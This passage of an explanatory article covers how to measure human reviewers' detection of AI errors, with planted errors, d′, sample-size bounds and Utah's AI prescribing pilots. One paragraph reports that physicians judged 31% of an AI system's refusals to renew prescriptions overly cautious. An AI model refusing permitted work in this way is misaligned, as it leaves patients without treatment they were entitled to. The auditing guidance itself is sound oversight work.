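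Training doesn't seem to remove this effect. Wolfe and colleagues (2013) tested 125 newly trained American airport screeners, who also detected threats better when half of the bags contained one than when at most one in 20 did. After a block of bags with frequent threats and feedback, the screeners detected rare threats better in the next block. Planted threats may therefore help keep screeners alert as well as measure how many they find.

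An organisation can plant errors in the same way by altering some correct AI outputs before reviewers see them. Suppose reviewers find 70 of 100 planted errors and correct 210 real ones in the same period. If they are equally good at finding both, the 210 are about 70% of the real errors, so there were about 300 in total and the reviewers missed about 90. With only 100 planted errors, the number missed could plausibly be from about 60 to 140.

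This estimate fails if the planted errors are easier or harder to find than the real ones. A tester who changes a dose from 5 mg to 500 mg learns little about whether reviewers would notice a missing "not". The most realistic errors to plant are probably those that auditors have already found in accepted cases, but reviewers missed these, so they may be harder to find than average. Reviewers could also learn to recognise planted errors, as screeners can learn to recognise artificial threats if the software reuses the same few images.

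If half of the test cases contain planted errors, reviewers will probably catch a larger share of errors than in their normal work, where errors are rare. Planting fewer errors makes the test more realistic, but it takes longer. If one case in 100 has a planted error and a reviewer checks 100 cases a day, collecting 100 results takes 100 working days. Pooling results from several reviewers is faster, but it gives a detection rate for the group and not for any individual. Even a few planted errors make errors more common than usual, so the measured detection rate may still be somewhat too high.

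The software must also restore the correct output as soon as the reviewer decides. Otherwise the test could lead to a patient getting the wrong dose.

### Counting correct answers that reviewers change

A test that counts only the errors people find rewards reviewers for changing everything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework for testing how well people work with AI, which scores checking tasks on two rates. The hit rate is the share of errors the person corrects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of true statements the person wrongly changes.

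They combine the two in a measure called d′ ("d prime"), which equals z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate). The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the person is better at telling errors from correct answers.

Suppose two reviewers each check 10,000 values, of which 100 are wrong:

| | Errors corrected | Correct values changed | d′ | Wrong values afterwards |
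|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Suspicious reviewer | 90% | 20% | 2.1 | 1,990 |
| Restrained reviewer | 70% | 1% | 2.9 | 129 |

The suspicious reviewer finds more errors but leaves the data far worse. Even the restrained reviewer removes 70 errors but adds 99, so accepting every value unchecked would have left fewer errors.

The same person becomes useful when the system sends only doubtful cases. In the earlier example, the system marked 500 values as doubtful, and 80 of them were wrong. The restrained reviewer would correct 56 of these errors and make about four correct values wrong, which would leave 48 errors in the whole set. The organisation therefore has to measure both rates on the mix of cases that reviewers receive.

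### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne creams to adults without a doctor's visit. Patients answer a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles, and the system chooses from a short list of approved treatments.

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a slightly different account, in which two physicians must independently approve each prescription in the first stage and the final stage is a monthly audit of at least 10% of prescriptions.

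The rule of three shows how much each stage could establish if the physicians found nothing wrong. The table assumes one prescription per patient and, for the last stage, 1,000 prescriptions a month:

| Stage | Prescriptions checked | 95% upper bound if all are right |
|---|---:|---:|
| Approval before issue | 100 | 3% |
| Review after issue | 400 | 0.75% |
| Both of these stages together | 500 | 0.6% |
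| Sampling, one month | 100 | 3% |
| Sampling, nine months | 900 | 0.33% |

ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports up to 500 patients for the second stage alone, which would lower that stage's bound to 0.6%. The total number of prescriptions sampled matters more than whether the sampling is weekly or monthly. If the system issued only 200 prescriptions a month, a 10% sample would contain 20, and a month with no errors in the sample would support a bound no lower than 14%.

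In the first stage, physicians can stop a wrong prescription, but in the second, the patient may have been using the cream for several days before anyone notices the error. Sampling leaves most prescriptions unchecked, so its main purpose is to detect a change in the error rate. Physicians will also review every case that involves a side effect or an escalation (a case the system passed to a person).

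ABC News reports that the pilot's targets for advancing include 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. Five disagreements among 100 patients would meet the agreement target but would also be compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 10%. Seeing no serious events in 100 patients would rule out only rates above 3%, which is not very informative for creams that should rarely cause serious harm.

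Physicians disagree with each other, so a physician's disagreement with an AI doesn't always mean the AI is wrong. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew a prescription in the pilot's first five months. The figure rose to 97% when a second physician reviewed the disputed cases and either physician's approval was enough. Counting either approval removes some needless objections, but it also removes justified ones when the second physician misses the problem. Agreement may also be too high if physicians see the AI's choice before making their own.

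The state also requires that the system miss no "hard stops", the conditions under which it must not prescribe, such as pregnancy or severe acne. Here the sample size is the number of patients who should have triggered a stop. If only five of the first 100 patients had such a condition and the system caught all five, it could still be missing up to 45% of such patients. Testers can get a better estimate by using several hundred invented patients who all meet a stopping condition. Utah has independent auditors stress-test the pilots' safeguards, which is a good use of targeted testing.

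The Utah Office of AI Policy requires more evidence in another pilot, in which the company Legion Health uses AI to renew existing psychiatric prescriptions. The system must reach more than 98% agreement on 250 requests checked beforehand, then more than 99% on 1,000 checked afterwards. Psychiatric drugs can do more harm than acne creams, which may justify the stricter test. But Nolla's system also has to make the diagnosis, and its smaller samples leave more uncertainty about how often it misdiagnoses patients.

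Utah has already tightened one of its sampling rules. Doctronic could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total. The revised agreement requires 250 prescriptions for each group of medications, so a good record with blood-pressure drugs can no longer substitute for a record with antidepressants.

### When to audit again

An audit describes the system at the time of sampling. After a model update, 3,000 clean cases from the old version don't show that the new version's error rate is below 0.1%. Peh and colleagues treat a change of model as a change of test, which means measuring the AI's performance again. They also recommend measuring it again when a task's wording changes, because a rewording that makes no difference to people can make the task easier or harder for an AI.

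The same applies to changes in the settings. Physicians considered 31% of the Doctronic AI's refusals to renew prescriptions "overly cautious", and the company's co-founder said it could tune the system to approve more. That might well help patients, but the earlier agreement rate for approvals wouldn't cover the additional prescriptions, which the system would previously have declined.

New kinds of input and new groups of users need fresh samples too. A system tested on typed invoices may fail on photographs of crumpled ones. A scribe tested in a quiet clinic may do worse in an emergency department, or with patients whose speech disorder causes long pauses. Changes in reviewers also matter, because the missed-error rate depends on who checks the output.

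A team can start by running the new version on old cases whose right answers auditors have already established. This quickly reveals errors that the old version didn't make, but the developers may have tuned the new version on the same cases, so the team also needs a new random sample. Smaller regular audits can pick up gradual changes that nobody announces. A sudden rise or fall in the share of deferred cases is another reason to investigate.

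The organisation should decide in advance what happens after a bad result. In Utah, companies must report a severe adverse event or critical system failure within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to approving every prescription. Companies also can't loosen the checks on their own. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires written approval from all parties for any amendment to Nolla's safety protocol.

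### Which figures should users see?

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) repeats Nolla's statement that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations. This figure is hard to interpret without a sample size. If the company counted two disagreements in 50 cases, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 12%. If it counted 200 in 5,000, the true rate would probably be no higher than 4.5%.

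Users can judge a system's reliability much better from the missed-error rate for each type of case, with the sample size and the date. A document-processing team might publish a table like this one, with invented figures:

| Type of value | Accepted values checked | Errors found | Missed-error rate | 95% upper bound | Audit date |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Typed | 3,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.1% | November 2026 |
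| Handwritten | 300 | 6 | 2% | 3.9% | November 2026 |
| From a new supplier's form | 10 | 0 | 0% | 26% | December 2026 |

Typed values and values from the new supplier's form both have a missed-error rate of 0%, but only the typed values have enough evidence for a user to skip further checks. An average over all three rows would hide this difference. The team should also state which version of the system it tested and what it counted as an error, since a misspelt street matters less than a wrong bank account number. Results from targeted samples belong in a separate table, so that readers don't mistake them for the error rate of ordinary cases.
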